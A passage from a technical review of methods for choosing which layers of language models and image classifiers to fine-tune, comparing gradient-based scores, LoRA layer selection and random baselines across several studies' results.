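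| Gradients of layers 1 and 2 | Link between them | Reduction, layer 1 alone | Reduction, layer 2 alone | Reduction, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 |

With a link of 0.8 and equal gradients, the two layers largely duplicate each other, so training the second adds very little. With a link of −0.8, training either layer makes training the other far more useful. When layer 2's gradient is zero, choosing layers by gradient would leave it frozen, yet training it alongside layer 1 nearly triples the reduction, because its gradient stops being zero as soon as layer 1 changes.

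Xu and colleagues prove that the joint reduction is at least 1/(1 + ρ) of the sum of the separate reductions, where ρ measures the strength of the links relative to the curvature and must be below 1. They argue that spreading the trained layers over the depth of the model raises this lower limit if links weaken with distance. But the limit describes the worst case, and strong links can also increase the joint reduction. They didn't measure the links in GPT-2, but inferred that they are weak from how well different choices of layers performed.

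Ye's sorting models show duplication in practice. Removing a single component with a high gradient and little apparent importance lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing all such components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. The sum of the separate losses would be a fairer baseline than the average loss for one component, which Ye uses. Still, the separate losses would add up to 43.8 points only if about 14 of a model's 20 components were of this kind. In this case, the high gradients were less misleading than removing one component at a time suggested.

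### Five of 35 layers in Qwen3-8B

Xu and colleagues also tested larger models, with LoRA matrices in only five layers. Their accuracy percentages for Qwen3-8B are below. SVAMP and MathQA, like GSM8K, are sets of mathematics problems, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Layers with LoRA | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest resnorm | 75.8 | 79.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
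| Five with middling resnorm | 70.0 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Five with the lowest resnorm | 61.3 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 50.4 |
| Five evenly spaced | 68.4 | 79.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| All 35 | 70.4 | 89.3 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

Training only the five layers with the highest resnorm gave a GSM8K score 5.5 points higher than LoRA in all layers, but scores on the other tests were 2.5 to 9.9 points lower. Training was 32% to 45% faster. Training only the five layers with the lowest resnorm was 55% to 75% faster, but accuracy was 10% to 17% lower in relative terms than with all layers. These five layers are closer to the output, which shortens the backward pass.

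Raw gradient norms would have been a poor guide to which layers to train on GSM8K. They peaked in the middle of the model and were smallest in the early layers, where LoRA worked best. Dividing them by the strength of the activations ranked the early layers first. But training evenly spaced layers, which needs no measurement, came within 1.5 points of training the highest-resnorm layers on average and did better on SVAMP and MathQA.

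The comparison doesn't include the model without LoRA, so it can't show how much of the fine-tuning gain is kept when only five layers are trained. The result also did not hold for LLaMA2-7B, where no choice of five layers exceeded 8.8% on GSM8K or 10.7% on SVAMP, compared with 20.2% and 39.3% for LoRA in all layers.

Since the best group of layers varied, Xu and colleagues propose recording it in a "Layer Card". They sort a model's layers into groups by resnorm, train each group on a few reference tasks, and record the accuracy and the compute used. For a new task, they compute the resnorms again and reuse the results from reference tasks with a similar ranking. They report that a card for GPT-2 takes 1.35 seconds to make, compared with about 20,000 seconds for LoRA training. That figure can only cover the resnorm measurements, because the card's accuracy results also require training.

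### What gradient norms are good for

A gradient norm indicates where the training loss is sensitive to small changes in the weights. *GRASS* describes its own score in similarly limited terms, as a ranking of layers by their short-term effect on optimisation and not as an absolute measure of importance. A first estimate of the gradient norm takes only a few batches and little compute, and most of the distortions from layer size, cancellation and scale are easy to check for at that stage.

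Once an optimiser is running, a better local estimate of each layer's effect on the loss is g · Δw, the dot product of the layer's gradient and the update the optimiser is about to make. This takes little extra compute and accounts for Adam's rescaling, different learning rates and the size of the layer. For a small enough step, the layers' values add up to the total change in the loss. The gradient should come from different examples than the update, because an update partly fits the noise in its own batch. If the gradient comes from prompts that test a particular behaviour, the same calculation estimates each layer's immediate effect on that behaviour.

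## Can training a few layers match training them all?

The direct way to test whether certain layers are worth training is to train them, freeze the others and measure the result. Comparing that result with training every layer shows only whether the chosen layers suffice, meaning that training them works about as well. To find out whether they are special, meaning that training them works better than training the same number of other layers, one also has to train other selections, such as random or evenly spaced layers. Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and found that training five evenly spaced layers worked nearly as well as training the five with the highest resnorm.

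Training a few layers might also match training them all on the new task while preserving more of the model's other abilities. Researchers usually check this by comparing scores on unrelated tests before and after fine-tuning. What they call retained capability is only a rough measure of whether training changed a single behaviour, because a model can keep its score on general-knowledge questions and still refuse fewer dangerous requests.

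### Are the layers that change most worth training?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. As in most earlier work, the largest changes were near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, its attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones, measured by the Frobenius norm of ΔW.

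To find where training helps most, they then divided each model into five equal blocks of neighbouring layers, put LoRA matrices in some of the blocks, and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best choice of blocks | Blocks in that choice, counted from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | Second, third and fourth |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third |

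Training only the first block gave 22% with the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% with the 32-billion-parameter one. Training only the last block of the smallest model gave 13.5%, while training all its layers gave 19%. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements for detecting hate speech, training only the first tenth of OLMo2-13B gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for the fifth tenth and 38.2% for the last.

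The layers that change most were therefore among the worst to train alone. Late layers trained alone have to work with whatever the frozen earlier layers output, whereas training every layer lets the earlier ones adapt too. If the frozen layers have dropped a detail that the task needs, no update near the output can recover it. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* also found that training its "critical" layers lowered the loss more than training others. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, those layers are at about the same depth as the best block of OLMo2-7B.

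The size of the benefit is less certain. The best choice of blocks differs between models, so the table compares the highest of several scores with a single baseline. This favours restricted training. Outside the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is only three points. Every selection was a run of neighbouring layers, so a middle block may be no better than the same number of layers spread through the model.

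Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are essential for following instructions, but when they trained only some layers, they tested the results on mathematics and hate speech rather than on that ability. They also swapped blocks of weights between base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, swapping the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show which layers an ability depends on.

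### Choosing the layers with the largest updates

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, also got good results with the opposite rule. They fine-tuned Gemma3-1B in the ordinary way, ranked its layers by the size of their weight updates, and trained the highest-ranked layers starting from the original model. If Gemma's updates peak near the output as OLMo2's do, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that these layers would be poor choices.

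The method doesn't alter the original MLP weights in the usual way. It first doubles the width of the MLP:

1. Every hidden unit gets an identical twin, with the same incoming weights.
2. The outgoing weights of both twins are half the original ones.
3. Training changes only the twins and leaves the originals frozen.

A unit with an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 0.4 contributes 2.4. If the unit is duplicated and its outgoing weight halved, each copy contributes 1.2, so the model's output stays the same until training starts. For mathematics, Adila and colleagues used a variant that trains all the incoming weights, old and new, and freezes the outgoing ones.

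Expanding 9 or 10 layers matched expanding every layer on the new tasks, and it cut the number of trained weights from about 60% of the original model's size to about 30%. Both versions used the same learning rate and number of steps. This is good evidence that a few layers suffice for tasks such as translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On MathQA, though, performance improved as the number of expanded layers rose from 1 to 20.

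Adila and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. They measured the effective rank of each layer's update during ordinary fine-tuning. The high-rank updates were in the early layers for sentence-pair tasks, in the middle and late layers for translation, and in almost every layer for MathQA. Training only a few layers might therefore be enough for a simple task but not for one that needs several steps of reasoning, and the best layers to train would depend on the task.

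The study didn't expand 10 random layers for comparison, so its results don't establish that large updates identify the right layers. They also give little support to the idea that restricting layers protects old abilities. With the original weights frozen, the score on the retention test stayed within two percentage points however many layers were expanded, so freezing those weights seems to have provided the protection.

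### Which updates can a model do without?

An earlier approach, used in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), was to train the whole model first and then work out which updates matter. The paper uses "alignment" to mean fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and "layer" to mean a single weight matrix. LLaMA 2-7B has 224 of these matrices, seven in each of its 32 transformer blocks.

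The model trains with LoRA (or full fine-tuning) until the loss settles. The updates then stay fixed while a second round of training learns one score s for each matrix:

W = W₀ + β · σ(s) · BA

Here β is LoRA's scaling constant, and σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the matrix keeps its whole update, and at 0 it returns to its original weights. Gradient descent on the training loss adjusts only the scores, so a matrix scores high if the loss would rise without its update. The original problem limits how many matrices may count as important, but Shi and colleagues solve a version without this limit. The scores therefore only rank the matrices, and the researchers choose the cut-off separately, usually keeping the top 75%.

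The Jaccard overlap between selections made with three sets of training examples ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 for LLaMA 2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two random selections of 75% of the matrices would already have an overlap of about 0.60, so these figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, but it is still strong. At an overlap of 0.90, about 84% of the matrices left out of one selection are also left out of the other, compared with 25% by chance. Repeating the procedure on the same data with a different random seed gave an overlap of 0.91 to 0.92, so changing the dataset altered the selection hardly more than changing the seed did.

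This fits the idea that different instruction datasets teach a model much the same thing. It doesn't conflict with Adila and colleagues' result, because translation and mathematics differ more than two collections of helpful responses do. The ranking also takes time to form. Overlap with the final selection rose from about 0.69 after 1% of training to 0.91 after 25%.

Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter helped slightly. In six comparisons on No Robots, a set of responses written by people, MT-Bench scores rose by 0.11 to 0.31 points out of 10, and MMLU scores by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Training only the top 30% of Mistral-7B's matrices came close to training all of them. The ranking requires a full training run, so it saves computation only if one reuses it for later tasks, as Shi and colleagues did.

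A low score means that the finished model can do without a matrix's update, not that the matrix was a bad place to train. If two matrices duplicate each other, the scores may favour one arbitrarily. Freezing a quarter of the matrices also leaves fewer weights to train, which can reduce overfitting regardless of which matrices are frozen. Gains from freezing the lowest-scoring quarter therefore support the ranking only to the extent that they exceed the gains from freezing a random quarter.

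### How well do random layers do?

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) included that kind of comparison in *Where to Adapt Matters*. Their method runs 100 training prompts through the unmodified model and measures how much each layer changes the direction of the running state. At the last token of each prompt, it takes the cosine similarity between the state entering the layer and the state leaving it. Layers with an average similarity below 0.85 get LoRA matrices, and the rest stay frozen.

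For example, suppose the incoming state is (1, 0). A layer that adds (0, 0.5) outputs a state whose similarity to the incoming one is 0.89, so that layer would not be trained. A second layer that adds (0, 1) lowers the similarity to 0.71, so it would be trained. A third layer that adds (1, 0) makes an addition as large as the second layer's, but this doubles the state's length without changing its direction. The similarity is 1, so the third layer would not be trained.

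The next table gives average accuracy after training on mathematics. "Maths" covers GSM8K, AQuA and SVAMP, and "other" covers three common-sense tests, which measure how well the model kept its other abilities.

| Model | Before training: maths / other | All layers: maths / other | Random layers: maths / other | Low-similarity layers: maths / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
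| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

On mathematics, training only the random layers scored within half a point of training every layer, and this held for all four models. Training the chosen layers scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than training the random ones. That difference is small given that the table has only one score per method and no measure of how much random selections vary.

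The choice of layers matters more for retained capability, but not consistently across models. Training random layers achieved 90% of the low-similarity layers' improvement over training all layers in Llama-3.2-3B, but only 16% in Mistral-7B. Something about the low-similarity layers evidently helped Mistral, while training fewer layers was mostly enough for the smaller Llama model.

The method selects much the same layers as a gradient score would, although it never computes a gradient. Pang and colleagues designed it as a substitute for the average squared gradient of a layer's weights that needs less computation, and its ranking correlates negatively with that score (Spearman correlations of −0.76 to −0.91). In their Llama models, the gradient score is generally high in the early layers, falls with depth and rises again at the end. The method should therefore favour the two ends of the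 network, which did worst in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Training time fell by 10% to 30%, and peak memory by 4% to 14%. The memory savings are modest because the frozen weights still take up space.

### A penalty instead of a freeze

Freezing is all or nothing. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, instead let every layer train but add a penalty to the loss for the size of each layer's update:

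loss = task loss + η · Σ p(layer) · ‖ΔW(layer)‖²

The factor p is 1 in the lowest third of the network and a small constant τ in the highest third. In the middle third, it falls from 1 to τ along a cubic curve. Halfway through that third, only an eighth of the drop remains, so with τ = 0.1, p would be about 0.21. A lower layer can still change if the change reduces the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

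The schedule is based on a form of activation patching, which suggested that the base model's knowledge is mainly in the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training a few layers at either end of a 32-layer Llama model. They evaluated the model on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and used MMLU to measure what it retained.

| Trained layers | AddSub, lowest layers | AddSub, highest layers | MMLU, lowest layers | MMLU, highest layers |
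|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 13.4% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 11.1% | 17.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |

This comparison holds the number of trained layers constant, and the highest layers do better on both tests. It doesn't test the middle layers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they are best. But it conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' ToxiGen result, where training the last tenth of the network worked less well than training the first tenth. The best score is also low for problems of this kind, and may reflect which layers learn quickly more than how well a finished run would do.

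The main results are harder to interpret because the scores for ordinary LoRA come from other work. Llama2-7B scored 65.3% on GSM8K with the penalty and 60.6% with ordinary LoRA. After training on common-sense questions, Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with the penalty and 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on learning several tasks in sequence, starting with the same common-sense training. There, ordinary LoRA scored 25.7% after the first task, which halves the gap. After three tasks, the scores were 23.6% with the penalty and 23.3% with ordinary LoRA.

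The study doesn't compare L2-LoRA with a uniform penalty, which would penalise every layer's update equally and also keep the model closer to its starting weights. So the benefit could come from having any penalty, rather than from applying it mainly to the lower layers.

### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format?

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Llama-7B scored 29.8% before fine-tuning, so its score could fall less than five points before reaching chance. A difference of a few points near chance is poor evidence that one method preserves knowledge better than another.

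The format of a model's answers can affect its retention scores even more than its knowledge does. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3-8B on code raised its common-sense score from 32.0% to 61.7%. Programming examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about everyday life. More plausibly, the model often failed to answer in the form the test requires until fine-tuning corrected this. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following the format. After training on mathematics in all layers, the same model scored 18.5% on Social IQA, far below the 33% expected from guessing among its three options. Of the four models in the table above, only Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B started well above chance, so their results deserve the most weight.

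Adila and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on translation or sentence pairs reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, their only retention test, to nearly zero. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so a model that had forgotten everything but still chose one would get about half right. Accuracy near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers. It would be useless to a user either way, but a few examples of the right format might fix its answers, whereas restoring lost knowledge would take much more training.

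Zhao and colleagues avoid the format problem by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the text of two instruction benchmarks. For OLMo2-13B on IFEval, perplexity was 14.53 before training, 14.70 after LoRA in all layers and 14.54 after LoRA in only the middle layers. Training only the middle layers preserved the original model better, but training all layers had raised perplexity by only 1.2%, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

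### What a fair comparison holds constant

An unrestricted run usually differs from a restricted one in more than which layers it trains, and it often has more trained weights. One can equalise the count by changing the LoRA rank, since matrices of rank 128 in 8 layers have as many weights as matrices of rank 32 in 32 layers of the same size.

The same learning rate also has a different effect when more layers train. Suppose each trained layer shifts the model's final state by the same amount. Training 32 layers then moves the state twice as far as training 8 if the shifts point in unrelated directions, and four times as far if they all point the same way. Training every layer may therefore cause more forgetting only because it moves the model further, and a lower rate or an earlier stop might have prevented this. Adila and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every method, whereas full fine-tuning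 often uses rates around a hundred times lower. With Adam, one step at 0.001 can change a weight of 0.02 by 5%. The high rate may partly explain why their baseline collapsed.

| Study | Trained weights, compared with the baseline | Learning rate and training length | Other choices of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Nearly equal | Not stated | Other blocks of neighbouring layers |
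| Pang and colleagues | Fewer | Same number of epochs, rate not stated | Random layers |
| Adila and colleagues | About half as many as when all layers grow | Same | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equal | Several baselines from other papers | Lowest and highest layers, in a side experiment |

A better design would train each selection of layers at several learning rates, choose the best rate on separate data, and compare retained capability between runs with equal scores on the new task. It would also include several random selections, to show how much results vary by chance, and one evenly spaced selection.

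Even without those controls, the studies' disagreement about depth is good evidence that many different small selections of layers suffice for a single task. Restricted training did well with layers in the lower middle of OLMo2, layers probably towards the two ends of Llama, and the layers that had moved furthest in Gemma. It also did well with Pang and colleagues' random layers. If only one region of a network were suitable for training, some of these selections should have failed. The best evidence that particular layers are special comes from Mistral-7B, whose retained capability was nearly eight points higher with the chosen layers than with random ones.

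## Do gradient norms pick the right layers to train?

A rule for choosing layers is only worth using if it beats training the same number of layers chosen at random or spaced evenly. Several rules score layers by their gradients, but not every study of them includes that comparison.

### One block of an image classifier

Lee, Chen and colleagues started this line of research in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2023), using image classifiers. They trained each network on a large dataset, then fine-tuned it on a small one that differed from the first, such as 1,000 corrupted photographs. In each run they trained one block of neighbouring layers and froze the rest, which they call surgical fine-tuning. On all seven of their main datasets, the best single block beat full fine-tuning.

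The best block to train depended on how the new data differed. The first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, and a middle or later block worked best for familiar classes with unfamiliar members, such as other kinds of vegetable. The last layer worked best when the images stayed the same and only their relation to the labels changed. The pattern also appeared in an image transformer. On medical images from a new hospital, training only the embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all layers. On satellite images from other regions and years, training only the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers.

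A network with two layers shows why the location matters. Suppose it computes

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ sets negative values to zero. If the new inputs are Ax instead of x, for some invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the original outputs exactly. Changing v may not help, because the frozen first layer can discard information that v would need. If the labels are instead multiplied by t, replacing v with tv is enough, whereas changing B may not be. For example, when every entry of v is positive, no choice of B can produce a negative output, so a network with a frozen last layer can't adapt to t = −1.

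This explains why training the wrong block does badly, but not why training everything does worse than training the right block. Lee and colleagues attribute that to the small amount of new data. They prove that in some settings, training only the first layer of a two-layer network reaches zero loss on the new distribution, while training both layers doesn't. When both are trained, the last layer changes to fit the few available examples and then no longer suits inputs those examples didn't cover. On corrupted photographs, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as the number of training images grew.

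### Relative gradient norm and signal-to-noise ratio

Finding the best block by trial requires one training run per block. Lee and colleagues therefore tested two gradient scores that need only one run in total. They call the first method Auto-RGN, after the relative gradient norm. At every epoch it takes three steps:

1. Divide the norm of each layer's gradient by the norm of its weights.
2. Rescale these ratios to lie between 0 and 1.
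3. Multiply each layer's learning rate by its rescaled ratio.

Suppose one layer has a gradient norm of 2 and a weight norm of 100, while another has a gradient norm of 1 and a weight norm of 10. Their ratios of gradient norm to weight norm are 0.02 and 0.1. If Auto-RGN rescales these by dividing by the largest, the second layer trains at the full learning rate and the first at a fifth of it, even though the first has the larger gradient. The networks train with Adam, which largely cancels the effect of gradient size on the updates, so Auto-RGN in effect restores it through the learning rate.

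The other method, Auto-SNR, uses the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient across training examples:

SNR = (mean gradient)² / variance of the gradient

If two examples give a weight gradients of 2 and 4, the mean is 3, the variance is 1, and the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 9. If they give −2 and 8, the mean is still 3, but the variance is 25 and the ratio is 0.36. Auto-SNR rescales the layers' ratios to between 0 and 1 and freezes every layer below a threshold, which the researcher has to tune.

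The table gives accuracy on the new data, in percent. Lee and colleagues chose the best block using separate validation images.

| What differs | Dataset | All layers | Best single block | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | CIFAR-C | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| Members of each class | Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
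| Members of each class | Entity-30 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| Labels | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 17.3 |
| Labels | Waterbirds | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Labels | CelebA | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 78.5 |

Auto-RGN never did worse than training all layers at the same rate, but its average gain was only 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the best block. It achieved about two thirds of the best block's total gain on the first four datasets, but only 13% on the last three. Training the last layer alone works best on those three, so the relative gradient norm seems not to have identified the right layer on the datasets where training it helped most.

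Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets. Its failure on CIFAR-Flip, which renumbers the ten classes in reverse order, suggests that it froze the layers that could have learned the new numbering. Auto-RGN can only slow a layer's training for an epoch at a time, so its mistakes do less harm.

The best evidence that relative gradient norms can find the right layers comes from an experiment in which the damaged block was known. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block and then fine-tuned the network. With noise in the first block, training only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, training only the second gave 68.8%, and training the whole network gave 87.8%. Auto-RGN reached 92.0%. It gave the damaged block the highest learning rates, whether the noise was in the first, second or third block. But the noise damaged only one block, and the others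 still fit the task. A language model that has to learn mathematics has no single damaged block, so the result may not carry over.

None of these comparisons included random learning-rate multipliers, so some of Auto-RGN's gain could come from giving most layers lower rates, regardless of which ones. Lee and colleagues did, however, try three base learning rates.

### Resampling layers by their gradients

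*GRASS*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, applies a gradient score to language models and keeps updating it, as IR-Tuning does. It reduces each layer's gradient g to the typical size of its slopes, averaged over T steps:

m = (1/T) · Σ √(‖g‖² / N)

N is the number of weights in the layer. The method runs 150 batches through the model without changing any weights, to get a first score for every layer. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

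p(layer) = exp(m/τ) / Σ exp(m/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. With τ = 0.02, three layers with scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. In the main experiments, GRASS draws two layers, trains them for 25 steps, updates their scores and draws again.

One of the baselines for GRASS is LISA, which also trains a few layers at a time but chooses among the middle layers at random, with equal probability. Another version of GRASS keeps the layer-selection probabilities from the first 150 batches for the whole run. The next table shows average accuracy on six arithmetic tests.

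| Model | All layers | Equal probabilities (LISA) | Gradient-based, measured once | Gradient-based, updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 33.5 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 60.2 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60.5 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

GRASS beat LISA by 0.6 to 4.2 points across all three models, and beat rank-128 LoRA by up to 4.4 points. Its results differed by at most 0.24 points across three random seeds, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps. On common-sense questions, its advantage over LISA was 0.7 to 1.3 points.

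Measuring the gradients once was no better than ignoring them, as LISA does. It did worse than LISA on TinyLlama, better on Gemma and the same on LLaMA2, averaging 0.1 points lower. *GRASS* presents this as evidence that the importance of layers changes during training. That may be true, but updating the scores could also help by making the method rotate through the layers. A layer that GRASS doesn't draw keeps its old score. If gradients shrink throughout the model as the loss falls, the scores of trained layers fall too, and the layers that weren't drawn become more likely to be drawn next. Pan and colleagues' results for LISA suggest that rotation is useful even without gradients.

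More than half of the gap between the two gradient-based versions of LLaMA2-7B comes from AQuA, where accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.6%. Random guessing among AQuA's five options would score 20%, so this difference has more to do with answering in the right form than with algebra.

The comparison with LISA is also confounded, because LISA drew new layers every 10 steps and GRASS every 25, and their learning rates differed. When GRASS drew new layers every 10 steps, its score on LLaMA2-7B fell from 59.6 to 57.1, only about half a point above LISA. The longer interval may therefore explain most of its lead on this model. Running LISA with a 25-step interval and the same learning rate as GRASS would test this.

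GRASS needed 19.1 gigabytes of memory for LLaMA2-7B, compared with 20.7 for LISA and 51.3 for full fine-tuning. The saving over LISA comes from moving Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory when a layer isn't using them. Moving them would work just as well if the layers were chosen at random.

### LoRA in the half with the largest gradients

*Aletheia* chooses which layers to train only once, before training starts. It measures gradient norms on five batches, puts LoRA matrices in the half of the layers with the largest total norms, and freezes the rest. Across ten models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with three seeds each, training took 16% to 28% less time than with LoRA in every layer, which was the only baseline.

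The time Aletheia saves doesn't show that it chooses the right layers. Leaving LoRA out of any half of the model would save a similar amount, and applying LoRA only to the upper half would probably save more because the backward pass could stop early. The gradient measurement is justified only if training the layers it selects produces a better model than training a random half, and the experiments include neither a random half nor the half with the smallest gradients.

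The models also learned somewhat less with Aletheia. In a second comparison on three models, Aletheia used the time it had saved to train for 250 steps instead of 200, but the loss on held-out text was still 10% to 18% higher than with LoRA in all layers.

The paper argues that this matters little because scores on other tests hardly changed, but its MMLU test had only 200 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would miss that score by more than about 3.5 points in a third of such tests, so a real loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.2 points lower with Aletheia than with LoRA everywhere, and Mistral-7B scored 1.5 points higher. Llama-3.1-70B scored 22.7% before training and after either kind of training. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so its unchanged score doesn't show that it kept its knowledge.

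### Choosing individual weights

*GEM* selects individual weights instead of whole layers, but it uses a layer score to decide how many to train in each. For every weight w, it divides the size of the slope by the size of the weight:

ρ = |∂L/∂w| / |w|

This ratio can exaggerate the importance of small weights, for the reasons that applied to dividing a layer's gradient by its weights. GEM then turns the ratios in a layer into shares, p = ρ/Σρ, and computes

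layer score = ‖ρ‖ · (−Σ p ln p)

The second factor is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the ratios are spread over more weights. Suppose two layers have four weights each, and the ratios are 2, 2, 2 and 2 in the first layer and 2.83, 2.83, 0 and 0 in the second. Both norms are 4, but the entropies are 1.39 and 0.69, so the first layer gets two thirds of the trainable weights. Within each layer, GEM trains the weights with the highest ratios.

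The baselines include randomly chosen weights and the weights with the largest gradients. The following table shows average scores on seven language tasks. All three selections train 0.1% of the model.

| Model | All weights | Random weights | Largest gradients | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 77.0 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 85.3 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 85.5 |

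Choosing the weights with the largest gradients was 0.8 to 3.6 points worse than choosing at random for all three models. This is fairly direct evidence against using raw gradient size to select individual weights. It doesn't settle the question for layers, because both baselines train the same number of weights in every layer.

GEM did better than random choice on average, but the gain was mixed on harder tasks. Phi-2 scored 48.8% on GSM8K with GEM, 48.0% with randomly chosen weights, and 53.4% when all weights were trained. It is also unclear whether the gradients contribute anything, because a weight close to zero gets a high gradient-to-weight ratio almost regardless of its gradient. A baseline that trained the smallest weights and ignored the gradients would test this.

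A separate experiment tests the choice of layers by varying how many weights are trained in each layer, while always picking those weights by their ratios. Compared with training an equal number in every layer, GEM's layer score raised results by 1.1 to 4.2 points across three models and two tasks. Using only the norm of the ratios, without the entropy, beat the equal split in five of the six cases. The gains are encouraging, but the smallest are about as large as an inconsistency in the paper. For OPT-1.3B on one task, two tables give 93.8% and 94.8% for what appears to be the same setup.

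### All 35 choices of three layer groups

A random baseline shows how only one or a few alternative selections of layers perform, but with a small enough network, one can train every possible selection. Pasichnyk (2026) did this in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* with ResNet-18, an image classifier whose layers he divided into seven groups. The paper is mainly about an optimiser setting, but in an earlier version he also claimed that gradients could identify the layers to repair.

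Pasichnyk started with a network that misclassified 453 of 10,000 test images and measured each group's gradient norm on the misclassified images. The largest norms were in block 3 (10.6), the first convolution (9.1) and block 2 (8.6). He then retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups for 30 epochs each, starting from the original network each time. Net errors fixed is the number of errors corrected minus the number of new ones.

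| Rank | Groups trained | Net errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 3 | 18 |
| 2 | First normalisation, block 3, block 4 | 15 |
| 3 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 2 | 14 |
| 11 | First convolution, block 2, block 3 (largest gradients) | 7 |
| 33 | First normalisation, block 1, block 4 | −13 |
| 34 | First normalisation, block 4, final classifier | −14 |
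| 35 | Block 1, block 4, final classifier | −20 |

The set of layers with the largest gradients ranked 11th of 35. A randomly chosen set would rank at least that high with a probability of 0.31. Pasichnyk withdrew his earlier claim.

The gradient-based choice still did better than the average set. The 15 sets that included block 3, the group with the largest gradient norm, fixed an average of 6.2 errors, while the 20 sets without it added an average of 1.4, so the average over all 35 sets was about 1.9 errors fixed. But the gradient-based choice was hardly better than the average set with block 3, which suggests that the groups ranked second and third added little. The result is also only weak evidence that gradient norms can identify the best group, because even if block 3 is the best group to train, a random ranking would put it first one time in seven.

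Pasichnyk is more confident in the bottom of the ranking, which he says reliably identifies layers that are harmful to retrain. The three groups with the smallest gradients were block 4, the first normalisation and the final classifier, and training them together gave the second-worst result. A random set would do that badly only 6% of the time. But a small gradient was not a bad sign for every group individually. The first normalisation, which has the second-smallest gradient, is in all three of the best sets, and block 4 is in one of them.

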